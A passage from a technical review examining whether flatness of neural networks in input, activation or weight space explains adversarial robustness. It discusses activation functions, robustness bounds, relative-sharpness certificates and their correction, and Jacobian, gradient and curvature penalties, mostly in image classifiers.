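| Replace the modified ResNet-18 with the standard one | 65.41 | 44.82 |
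| Lower the learning rate during training instead of keeping it fixed | 65.41 | 55.95 |

The learning-rate schedule alone changed robust accuracy by 9.46 points, about three times the advantage of x·σ(14x) over GELU. A function that appears more robust may simply suit the chosen schedule better.

The test was also weaker than AutoAttack. Dang and colleagues compared the functions under the fast gradient sign method, which alters an image in one step,

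x′ = x + ε·sign(∇_x L),

where the gradient ∇_x L shows how the loss changes with each pixel. This moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the loss according to the gradient at the original image. If the loss bends between x and x′, a better perturbation may exist, and an attack with several steps can find it by recomputing the gradient.

Dang and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the images before testing, because noise can disrupt a carefully chosen perturbation. The noise was typically larger than the attack, which changed each pixel value by only 0.031. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and look for a perturbation that still works despite it. Dang and colleagues note that stronger or adaptive attacks have defeated defences based on randomness.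 Their scores therefore measure both resistance to a simple attack and tolerance of noise, which makes them hard to compare with those of Yu and colleagues.

### Saturated units and random noise

A hidden unit on a flat stretch of its activation function blocks small amounts of noise, but the layer's total noise falls much only if many units are on such stretches. Suppose equal, independent noise enters every unit of a ReLU layer, and a fraction q of the units stay off. The others pass the noise on unchanged, so the noise after the activation function is √(1 − q) times its original size. With half the units off, 71% remains. Reducing the noise to a tenth would require turning off 99% of the units, leaving very few to carry information about the image.

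SiLU blocks slightly less noise than ReLU. If half the units are at −2 and half at 2, SiLU lets 77% of the noise through. *LayerAct* (2023) reports that in networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, the outputs of SiLU and HardSiLU units fluctuated slightly more under noise than those of ReLU units.

LayerAct functions are designed to avoid depending on individual saturated units by adjusting each unit's output according to the whole layer. In the same test, their outputs fluctuated much less than those of any function that acts on each unit separately, even though the input noise was similar. The variation between images also fell, so the improvement wasn't limited to images that saturated many units.

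This is evidence of lower sensitivity inside the network, not necessarily of more robust predictions. If an activation function halves both the noise and the differences between classes, the classifier is no better at telling the classes apart. The test also used random noise, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to an attack.

Making each unit flatter can interfere with training. Krause's GEM function is 0 for negative x and

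x^(2N+1) / (1 + x^(2N))

for positive x. With a larger N, the function stays closer to 0 for inputs between 0 and 1 and rises more sharply around 1. This resembles one step of the rounding function in the theory of error correction. Krause trained a ResNet-20 with several values of N, three times each:

| N | Slope at x = 0.5 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
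| 1 | 0.52 | 91.75 | 67.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 90.37 | 66.22 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 87.93 | 42.13 |
| 9 | 0.00007 | 35.75 | 1.00 |

The runs averaged 35.75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 44.60, which is what we would get if two runs stayed at 10%, the accuracy of guessing, and the third reached about 87%.

The slope of an activation function multiplies both the perturbation passing forward through the network and the training signal passing back. Krause attributes the failures to a loss of training signal, because most inputs to the units fall in the range that a large N flattens. A network could still build plateaus by combining several GELU or ReLU units, as in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), without an activation function that is itself a step.

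### Flatness as an explanation for the differences

Yu and colleagues explain the decline in robustness above a maximum of 10 by the sharpness of the loss in weight space. For a network with one hidden layer, output f and squared loss ½(f − y)², the second derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w between input x and a hidden unit is

(u·φ′(z)·x)² + (f − y)·u·φ″(z)·x²,

where z is the input to the unit and u is its outgoing weight. The first term depends on the slope of the activation function, and the second on its curvature. With u = 0.5, x = 2, φ′ = 0.5 and an error f − y of 0.2, the first term is 0.25. The second is 0.32 if φ″ is 0.8, and 2.8 if φ″ is 7.

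A large maximum of φ″ doesn't make the second term large for every unit, because φ″ is large only in a narrow range. The term also disappears as the error f − y approaches zero. Yu and colleagues argue that curvature matters in adversarial training because errors remain substantial.

To test this explanation, they combined the loss's second derivatives with respect to all the weights into one number. It was smallest when the maximum of φ″ was between 4 and 10, the same range in which adversarially trained networks were most robust. However, they measured this number on networks with standard training, not on the networks whose robustness they tested. Standard training usually makes errors on the training images very small, so the curvature term should matter least in these networks. The number also depends on how the network divides its scale between incoming and outgoing weights, and this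 division can change without affecting any output. The matching ranges suggest that a flatter loss caused the greater robustness, but they don't establish it.

Much of the difference in robust accuracy also comes from better classification of unaltered images. An attack counts as a success only if the network classified the unaltered image correctly. Replacing GELU with x·σ(14x) raised robust accuracy by 3.10 points and clean accuracy by 2.36 points, so the share of images lost to the attack fell by only 0.74 points. Replacing ELU with x·σ(14x) raised robust accuracy by 11.68 points and clean accuracy by 8.85.

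The networks still differ in stability. Among the images each network had classified correctly, the attack changed the label of 45% for ELU, 39% for GELU and 37% for x·σ(14x). These percentages don't show whether the more stable networks respond less to a perturbation or have a larger gap between the scores of the top two classes. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the Jacobian with respect to the image or the width of any plateau, so they didn't test whether flatness in the input or activation space explains the difference.

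## Bounds and correlations between flatness and robustness

The comparisons of activation functions don't settle whether flatter networks are more robust, but part of the answer doesn't need an experiment. A classifier's label can't change if its logits change by less than a threshold set by the gap between the top two.

### How far the logits can move before the label changes

Suppose the top logit is z₁, the runner-up is z₂, and the margin is m = z₁ − z₂. A perturbation adds some amount e_i to each logit. The runner-up catches up only if

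e₂ − e₁ ≥ m.

The left side is the dot product of e with the vector (−1, 1, 0, …, 0), which has length √2. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so e₂ − e₁ ≤ √2·‖e‖. The runner-up therefore can't catch up unless

‖e‖ ≥ m/√2.

The predicted label cannot change while the logits move less than m/√2 in L2 distance, where m is the gap between the top two logits. The remaining classes start at least as far behind as the runner-up, so they need at least as large a change to catch up. If the top two logits are 9 and 2, the threshold is 7/√2 ≈ 4.95. Lowering the first by 3.5 and raising the second by 3.5 moves the logits by exactly this distance and produces a tie, so no larger threshold would guarantee the same label.

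When r = m/√2 in the formal definition of a plateau, every point on the plateau has the same label. If the plateau contains the ball of radius ρ around an input, no perturbation shorter than ρ can change the label. This certifies worst-case robustness, because the ball includes every direction.

Experiments along sampled paths can't provide this certificate, because each crossing they find gives only an upper bound on ρ.

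The threshold m/√2 is often far too cautious for a language model, which has a logit for every token it can produce. Adding 0.01 to each of 50,000 logits moves them by 2.24 in L2 distance without changing any prediction. Many plateau experiments also measure the response in the residual stream, where the threshold doesn't apply directly. If we ignore normalisation, the final matrix computes logit i as u_i·h, where h is the final residual stream. Token j can then overtake token i only if h moves by at least (z_i − z_j)/‖u_i − u_j‖, and the safe distance is the smallest of these values over all j. This distance can differ between prompts, so a residual stream response of 20 could be enough to change the next token for some prompts but not others.

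### Random and worst-case perturbations of a linear score

Random perturbations can understate the effect of the worst perturbation, as in the case of a linear score s(x) = w·x with d-dimensional input. The worst perturbation of length ε points along w and changes the score by ε‖w‖. For a random direction u of length 1, the average of (w·u)² is ‖w‖²/d, because the squares add up to ‖w‖² over any d orthogonal directions and u is equally likely to point in any direction. A random perturbation of length ε therefore typically changes the score by only about ε‖w‖/√d.

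A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs, so the worst perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical random one of the same length. If the decision boundary is 1 unit away along w, a random perturbation has to be about 55 units long to reach it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

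Trying more random directions helps very little, because even the best of a million typically has only about 9% of its length along w. For small perturbations, the same calculation applies to the difference between two logits of a smooth network, with the gradient of that difference in place of w.

Limiting the change to each pixel doesn't remove the gap. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation changes the score by ε·Σ|w_i|, while changing each pixel by ε with a random sign typically changes it by ε‖w‖. The ratio of these changes is again 55 if all the weights have the same size, and close to 1 if a single pixel has nearly all the weight.

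### Flat networks near a boundary and steep networks far from one

A network can be very flat at a point close to a boundary. Consider a classifier with one input x and two logits, kx/2 and −kx/2. The probability of the first class is σ(kx), and the label changes at x = 0 whatever the value of k. The table compares two values of k at x = 0.1.

| Quantity at x = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
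| Probability of the first class | 0.525 | 0.99995 |
| Slope of that probability | 0.249 | 0.0045 |
| Slope of the logit vector | 0.71 | 70.7 |
| Margin | 0.1 | 10 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Increasing k makes the probability 55 times flatter because the softmax saturates, but the boundary doesn't move. Someone who measured only the slope of the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the second network tolerates larger perturbations.

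The logits give the opposite impression, since they are 100 times steeper in the second network. This isn't a weakness either, because the margin is 100 times as large. At x = 5, the second network is just as steep, yet its boundary is 5 units away. If the logits never move by more than L times the length of a perturbation, the label is safe up to a distance of

m/(√2·L).

This gives 0.1 for both networks in the table. The label's robustness depends on the margin relative to the slope of the logits, and the slope used must be valid throughout the region, not just at the starting point.

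A small loss of accuracy under attack is not enough to call a network robust, because a constant network, which is flat everywhere, loses no accuracy under attack but is useless.

### Jacobian norms and performance on new images

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) made the largest early comparison of flatness in input space. They measured the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the image, averaged it over test images, and compared the average with the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

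The study included 335,671 fully connected networks trained with random settings, including five activation functions, five optimisers, widths from 1 to 65,536 units and depths of up to 65 layers. The main comparison covers 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and 2,097 that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100. Because all of these networks had fitted the training data, differences in the gap between training and test performance came almost entirely from the test images.

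Novak and colleagues found that networks with a smaller Jacobian norm had a smaller generalization gap, and a separate, smaller experiment gave the same result. They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Data augmentation, ReLU activations, small training batches, and correct rather than random labels all reduced both the gap and the norm. The number of activation regions along a path near the data didn't predict the gap across networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch.

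The networks were also flatter near their training data. In one test, the input followed an ellipse through three handwritten digits of different classes. The Jacobian norm fell sharply near each digit but stayed uniform along random ellipses that passed far from any real image. This resembles GPT-2's lower sensitivity around natural activations, although here the perturbation is applied to the pixels.

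The result links sensitivity to small random perturbations with accuracy on ordinary new images. Novak and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from adversarial robustness.

Confidence may also explain part of the correlation. Under simplifying assumptions, Novak and colleagues show that the slope of the correct class's probability, p, is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001, so the output is as flat around a confident mistake as around a confident correct answer. Some misclassified images did have norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. A network that is unsure about fewer test images will tend to have a lower average norm, whether or not its decision boundaries are further away. The norm for the logits, which don't saturate in this way, predicted test performance less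 well.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with adversarial images, which often end up in flat regions where the network is confident and wrong. They measured flatness in weight space, where high confidence also produces flatness.

### From weight-space flatness to feature robustness

Petzka and colleagues connect weight-space flatness to a property they call feature robustness. They take the features φ(x) that enter one chosen layer, replace them with φ(x) + αAφ(x), where A is a matrix that does not lengthen any vector, and average the change in loss over the training sample. The network is feature robust if this average stays between −ε and ε for every α from 0 to δ.

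Petzka and colleagues relate robustness to performance on new data by splitting the generalisation gap into two parts. The first is the average change in loss when the features move within small clouds around the training examples. The second measures how badly those clouds represent the true distribution. If they represent it well, robustness within the clouds determines the gap.

The clouds come from choosing A as a random rotation multiplied by a small number, which moves each feature vector to a random point on a sphere around it. The flatness here is in weight space, and it predicts robustness averaged over random perturbations of internal features, not the worst case for each image.

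Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, also start from weight-space flatness. They try to explain why few hidden units are active in the MLP layers of trained networks. In their account, ordinary training tends to find flat minima, and for a well-trained network this flatness is roughly equivalent to robustness against perturbations of its weights and hidden features. A network can achieve this robustness by keeping most hidden units on flat stretches of their activation function.

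Peng and colleagues call this gradient sparsity, because few units have a nonzero slope. It differs from activation sparsity, in which few units have a nonzero output. The two coincide for ReLU, but a saturated tanh unit has a large output and a slope near zero.

Smaller weights could make a network robust in the same sense without sparsity. Peng and colleagues argue that training tends to increase the weights, and that most of the relevant nonzero eigenvalues in two transformers differ by at most a factor of 100, which leaves sparsity as the main remaining way to achieve this robustness.

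Their "implicit adversarial robustness" concerns hidden features and weights, not attacks on the input. Inactive units block part of the random noise, but an attacker can aim the whole perturbation at the active units, so sparsity may reduce the worst-case response much less than the response to random noise.

### Flatness of the loss on attacked images

The choice of loss also matters. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied the robust loss, the loss on images that an attack has altered. They asked how much this loss changes when the weights change, and whether flatness in this sense correlates with robustness on new images.

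According to Stutz and colleagues, we can't expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with robustness. In adversarial training, the robust loss became less flat as the networks overfitted, with the loss still falling on training images but rising on test images. This link between flatness and robustness is more direct than the others because the robust loss already includes the attack, but it doesn't show that a flat ordinary loss makes a network with standard training robust.

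### Augmentation, corruption and attacks

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, compared plain training with five augmentation methods, which train on altered copies of the images. They used the same kind of network for each and measured weight-space flatness in three ways, each comparing the loss at the trained weights with the loss at nearby weights. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Lower values are better in every column, and the last three columns are error rates in percent.

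| Training | PAC-Bayes flatness | LPF flatness | Local sharpness | Corrupted images | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 166.72 | 1.01 | 10.28 | 30.54 | 77.67 | 98.48 |
| AugMix | 116.70 | 0.52 | 7.42 | 15.24 | 70.68 | 99.57 |
| RandAugment | 113.68 | 0.46 | 7.32 | 19.65 | 76.30 | 99.86 |
| PixMix | 105.30 | 0.37 | 9.19 | 10.57 | 65.24 | 99.46 |
| DeepAugment | 66.89 | 0.71 | 11.13 | 31.92 | 91.07 | 100.00 |
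| StyleAug | 122.76 | 1.14 | 19.84 | 30.50 | 91.13 | 99.97 |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter minima than plain training by all three measures, and much lower error on natural corruptions. They also helped somewhat against the L2 attack, which limits the total length of the perturbation. But they gave no protection against the L∞ attack, which limits the change to each pixel. All six networks misclassified more than 98% of those images, and plain training did slightly better than the rest.

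The DeepAugment results show how much the link between flatness and robustness depends on how flatness is measured. By the PAC-Bayes measure, DeepAugment gave by far the flattest minimum, and by LPF it gave a flatter one than plain training, yet it made all three error rates worse. Local sharpness fits the results better, though by that measure PixMix was the sharpest of the three successful methods and still had the lowest error on corrupted images.

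The comparison can't show that flatness caused the improvements. Augmentation may help a network handle fog or blur by training it on similar images. In that case, flatness and robustness would both be effects of the training data. The pattern also varies between datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix reduced error on corrupted images by 13.07 points but increased error under the L2 attack by 5.68 points.

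Yoo and Yoon's results support their claim that an augmentation helps if it produces many images close to the original, but not their claim that more such images bring larger gains. DeepAugment and StyleAug produced almost no nearby images on CIFAR and didn't help there. But on CIFAR-100, PixMix had lower error than AugMix on both corrupted and attacked images, even though only 0.12% of PixMix images were within a distance of 0.5 from the original, compared with about 10% of AugMix images.

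They also offer a proof that links the two spaces. If augmentation keeps the loss low within a distance γ of each image, the loss also stays low for weight changes of length up to

γ·σ_min/σ_max,

where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the output's Jacobian with respect to the image, and σ_max is the largest with respect to the weights. The guarantee uses the worst ratio over all images. With σ_min = 0.01 and σ_max = 100, it covers weight changes of only γ/10,000. On a plateau in input space, σ_min is close to zero, so the flatter the network is there, the less this argument guarantees about its weights.

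### A robustness certificate from relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues tried to turn weight-space flatness into a worst-case guarantee. They split a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which produces the features h = φ(x), and a last layer with a weight matrix W that turns h into logits. For one example, their flatness measure is

κ = ‖W‖²·‖h‖²·(1 − Σ_j p_j²),

where the p_j are the class probabilities. They call κ relative sharpness, since a lower value means a flatter loss. The last factor is close to 0 when the network is confident and largest when all classes are equally likely.

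The certificate takes four steps:

1. Suppose φ never stretches distances by more than a factor L. A perturbation of length δ then moves the features by at most Lδ.
2. By Petzka and colleagues' identity, moving the features has the same effect on the loss as changing W. If ‖h‖ is at least h₀, the relative size Δ of this change is at most Lδ/h₀.
3. The loss then rises by at most a term proportional to Δ and the gradient, plus Δ²κ/2, plus a remainder proportional to Δ³.
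4. Training has reached a minimum, so the gradient is zero and the first term disappears.

For K classes and n features, this leaves

increase in loss ≤ L²δ²κ/(2h₀²) + K·n·L⁶δ³/(24h₀³).

Solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss shouldn't rise by more than a chosen amount ε. To guarantee the correct label, the total loss has to stay below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which keeps the correct class's probability above one half.

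Even if every step were correct, weight-space flatness alone wouldn't be enough to guarantee robustness. The bound also depends on L, which measures how strongly the features respond to changes in the input pixels, a form of input-space flatness. L can be large in a deep network, and the last term of the bound contains its sixth power. Walter and colleagues don't intend the bound to be tight in practice. Their argument that the last layer determines the curvature of earlier layers also doesn't cover transformers, because attention can add its own curvature.

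To test the effect of sharpness, the last layer's weights were multiplied by values from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Larger multipliers make the network more confident, which lowers κ by more than the growth of ‖W‖² raises it. For two classes with a margin of 2, the last factor in κ is 0.21. Multiplying W by 5 raises the margin to 10 and lowers this factor to 0.00009. Since ‖W‖² grows only 25-fold, κ falls to about a ninetieth of its original value.

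Walter and colleagues then tracked the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 along the path of a weak attack with 25 steps of length 0.001. With a large scaling factor, the loss stayed almost constant and then rose suddenly, while with a small one it rose steadily from the first step. Images with lower sharpness at the start generally had wider flat stretches.

These curves resemble activation plateaus, but they provide little information about the distance to a decision boundary. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, so if we ignore any offsets in the last layer, the labels and boundaries stay the same. The flat stretch comes from saturation, as in the one-dimensional example. Walter and colleagues likewise conclude that the flat stretches are too narrow to prevent changes of label.

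Under a stronger attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 over ten steps, relative sharpness rose, peaked at the decision boundary, and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. The attacked image had crossed from one flat region into another, where the network predicted the wrong class with high confidence. Low sharpness therefore doesn't indicate that a prediction is correct.

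### The missing first-order term

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the last step of the certificate. Training minimises the average loss over a dataset, so at a minimum the gradients of the individual examples add up to zero, but each can be nonzero. The first term therefore has to stay in the bound for an individual example.

The problem appears in a dataset of three examples with the same input, x = 1, where two belong to class 1 and one belongs to class 0. The best prediction for x = 1 gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which requires the class-1 logit to exceed the class-0 logit by ln 2. Training on the two class-1 examples increases this difference, training on the class-0 example decreases it, and at ln 2 the two effects cancel.

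If we move the input of a class-1 example from 1 to 0.99, its loss rises by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's bound of 0.000011. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the certificate gives a safe radius of about 0.03, but this step of only 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance. The certificate is therefore wrong about the loss, although the predicted label doesn't change because the decision boundary is at x = 0.

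The error also matters in trained networks. Opazo took the features of 2,048 test images in each of five CIFAR-10 ResNets and moved them in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For steps of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the rise in loss exceeded the quadratic term in all 10,240 cases. With a tolerance of 0.10, a radius based only on curvature let the loss rise too much in 24% of cases.

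Opazo's corrected bound applies to any perturbation e of the features:

increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖·‖e‖ + D²‖e‖²/8.

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. In the three-example dataset, ‖g‖ is 0.231 and D is 0.693, so the bound for a step of 0.01 is 0.002317, just above the true rise of 0.002316. The safe radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.03 to 0.0004.

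Under the corrected bound, saturation increases the certified radius only up to a point. For a very confident correct prediction, g is close to zero and the certified radius for a tolerance ε is about √(8ε)/D. With ε = 0.5, this is 2 for D = 1 and 0.2 for D = 10. Scaling up the last layer therefore eventually shrinks the certified radius, even though the boundaries don't move. The bound is safe but conservative. In the ResNets, it was typically only 4% above the true rise for the smallest steps, but 38 times the true rise for steps of 1% of the features' length. The radius must be divided by L to cover changes to the image, so the guarantee still depends on how sensitive the network is to its pixels.

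### One classifier with several values of sharpness

Relative sharpness has a second problem that doesn't depend on the missing term. Adding the same vector v to the weights of every class increases every logit by v·h. Softmax doesn't change when all logits shift equally, so the predictions stay the same, but ‖W‖² changes, and so does κ.

In the three-example dataset, the weights of the two classes are 0 and ln 2, and ‖W‖² is 0.48. Adding 10 to both weights raises ‖W‖² to about 214, which makes relative sharpness 446 times as large even though the classifier is unchanged. Relative flatness was designed for a different symmetry, in which one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink.

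Relative sharpness κ can still be a valid upper bound on curvature for both sets of weights, since the exact curvature measure is the same for both and κ is at least as large in each case. If the exact value is 1, then 2 and 900 are both valid upper bounds. But a robustness radius based on κ will differ between the two sets of weights, although the classifier has only one true radius.

Opazo corrects this by subtracting the average class vector from every row of W before computing ‖W‖². This gives the smallest value of κ that any common shift can produce, so equivalent descriptions get the same score. In the ResNets, κ was initially only 10% to 12% above this minimum, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the excess during training. Another common convention, which sets the weights of one class to zero, doubles κ on average. Even the corrected score isn't tight, and in transformers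 trained on modular addition it was more than 100 times the exact measure.

The dependence on the description also matters when κ is part of the training objective, as in earlier work that tested whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. Opazo ran 45 paired tests, each using two copies of a trained model. The copies made the same predictions, but a common shift made κ 100 times larger in one of them. Both then received one training update with the same batch and optimiser state.

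The update separated the two copies in all 45 pairs: 20 small transformers and 10 MLPs trained on arithmetic, 10 classifiers on fixed CIFAR-10 features, and 5 complete ResNets. In the MLPs, the copies then disagreed on 15% to 21% of predictions. In the ResNets, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. When the average class vector was removed from κ, the copies stayed almost identical.

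The tests show that intervening on κ isn't simply intervening on the flatness of the classifier's function. They don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary training, because Opazo deliberately used shifts much larger than those in the trained ResNets. They also don't measure robustness to attacks.

Longer CIFAR-10 runs gave a less artificial result. Networks trained with the uncorrected term were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than networks trained without it. The networks trained with it gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the term and made a scheduled change to the optimiser settings. The term clearly affected generalisation, but the experiments couldn't show whether the exact form of relative flatness is necessary for it.

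## Experiments that change flatness or cross a boundary on purpose

Flatness and robustness can be correlated because both depend on something else, such as the training images or the network's confidence. An experimenter can rule out some of these causes by changing flatness on purpose. For example, they can train two networks with the same architecture and data, penalize steepness in only one of them, and then attack both. The penalty may also change other properties, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate flatness.

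In a language model, the experimenter can instead move an activation from one flat region to another without changing the network. If the measured boundaries matter to the computation, their positions should predict when the output changes.

### Penalties on the Jacobian norm

*Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) penalised the Jacobian norm during training, in order to move decision boundaries away from the training examples. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) used a similar penalty in an extra phase after ordinary training. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, made the penalty cheap enough for large datasets. Their training minimises

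L + (λ/2)·‖J‖²,

averaged over a batch of images. L is the ordinary loss, J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the pixels, ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the norm from

‖J‖² = C · average of ‖vJ‖²,

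where C is the number of classes and v is a random direction of length 1 in the space of logits. One random v per image was enough, and training took between 1.3 and about 2 times as long as usual.

The table shows their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, is another common way to improve performance on new images.

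| Training | Jacobian norm | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 115.1 | 76.8 |
| Weight decay | 29.4 | 77.8 |
| Dropout | 184.2 | 80.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 4.0 | 75.4 |

The Jacobian penalty made the network 29 times flatter and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. Dropout gave the steepest network and the best clean accuracy, the opposite of what the correlation Novak and colleagues found would suggest. However, this table shows the slopes of the logits, and they found a weaker correlation for those than for the slopes of the probabilities.

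Hoffman and colleagues found that the penalty could typically double the perturbation needed to fool a network, with little loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, the penalty also improved robustness more than adversarial training did, but that baseline was weak because its training images differed from the originals by at most 0.01 per pixel, while one of the test attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.125.

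In a preliminary ImageNet experiment, the penalty made the network more robust to attacks but not visibly more robust to random noise. This is surprising because the Frobenius norm measures the typical response to random directions. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the network already tolerated noise well.

*DREG* (2026) returns to an older idea, penalising each layer separately. Its penalty is

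(1/L) Σ_l Σ_i φ′(z_i)²·‖W_i‖²,

where L is now the number of layers, and W_i holds the weights into unit i of layer l. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weights or by moving units to flat stretches of their activation function. But the penalty doesn't register plateaus that come from cancellation. In ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the hidden layer contributes 1 to the inner sum on the boundary, where one unit is on, and 2 on the upper plateau, where both are. Hoffman and colleagues also note that several earlier researchers found that layer-wise penalties reduced clean accuracy and brought only marginal gains in robustness.

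### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the slope of the loss instead of the slopes of the logits. They minimised

0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇_x L‖₁,

where ‖∇_x L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes with respect to the pixels, ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the images. If an attack may change each pixel by a very small amount ε, the largest possible rise in the loss is about ε‖∇_x L‖₁. The penalty therefore approximates adversarial training, without generating any attacked images.

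They started with a pretrained Swin Transformer, an image classifier built from transformer blocks, and tested the results with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust at 1/255 (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

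The penalty raised robust accuracy from 0% to 51.58% and lowered clean accuracy by 6.41 points. The gain in robust accuracy is large by current standards, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without robust training to below 10% accuracy. Each training step took about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, compared with 3.9 times for adversarial training.

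The gradient penalty's success depended heavily on the activation function. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU and briefly retrained it. With GELU, the gradient penalty gave almost the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training, while with ReLU, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. By contrast, they note that an earlier study of adversarial training found only small gains from smooth activation functions.

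GELU's advantage here is likely due to the penalty giving ReLU networks an incomplete training signal. A ReLU unit's slope doesn't change until the unit switches, so a small change in its offset usually has no effect on the Jacobian. A formula by Hoffman and colleagues shows that the signal from a Jacobian penalty to every offset depends on φ″, which is zero for ReLU away from the kink. A ReLU network can still become flatter by changing its weights, as their CIFAR-10 ReLU network did. The advantage therefore seems to come from how GELU responds to training, not from GELU being a flatter function.

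A small gradient at an image does not guarantee robustness. In an ordinary ResNet-50, about 25 of 10,000 images survived a ten-step gradient attack, and their average gradient norm was 0.030, compared with 3,021 for the others. AutoAttack then reduced accuracy to 0.00%. The region around the surviving images was apparently so flat that the simpler attack couldn't reach a boundary.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also improved robustness by training networks so that their gradients concentrated on the edges of objects, without directly penalising the gradients' size. Robustness may therefore depend on which parts of an image a network is sensitive to, as well as on how sensitive it is.

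### Penalties on input curvature

Adversarial training makes the loss bend less around an image, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They wanted to know whether this was a cause of robustness or a by-product. If the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, and its gradient has length g, the distance to the nearest adversarial image is at least

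(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1),

where ν is the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction. The bound assumes that the loss is quadratic around the image. With g = 1 and c = 0.5, the guaranteed distance is 0.31 for ν = 4 and 0.09 for ν = 100. As ν approaches 0, it approaches 0.5.

Their method, CURE, adds

γ·‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

to the loss. It compares the gradient at the image x with the gradient a short step h away. The direction z uses the sign of the gradient at each pixel, because the loss tends to curve strongly there. They retrained ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data and tested them with projected gradient descent. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and 12 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. In the table, each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, in percent.

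| Network and data | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 81.2 / 36.3 | 79.4 / 43.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 41.4 | 87.3 / 45.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3 / 0.9 | 91.1 / 28.4 | 93 / 33 |

For the WideResNet, raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered robust accuracy only to 41.1%. An attack that doesn't use gradients left robust accuracy at 44.5%, so misleading gradients probably don't explain the gain. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the ImageNet results.

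CURE trains networks to have low curvature, which is not the same as flatness. Its robustness gain is therefore evidence that sharp boundaries close to an image reduce robustness, but it doesn't show that a plateau is better than a gentle slope.

*SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a more recent curvature penalty by Rocamora and colleagues for adversarial training with one-step attacks. These attacks take little compute, but training with them can suddenly produce a network that resists them and fails against stronger attacks. ELLE picks two random points near the image and a third on the line between them. It penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the loss expected there if it changed linearly between the first two. If the loss is 1 and 3 at the two ends and 1.2 halfway between them, the expected loss is 2 and the penalty is (1.2 − 2)² = 0.64. Computing the penalty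 takes three forward passes and no second derivatives.

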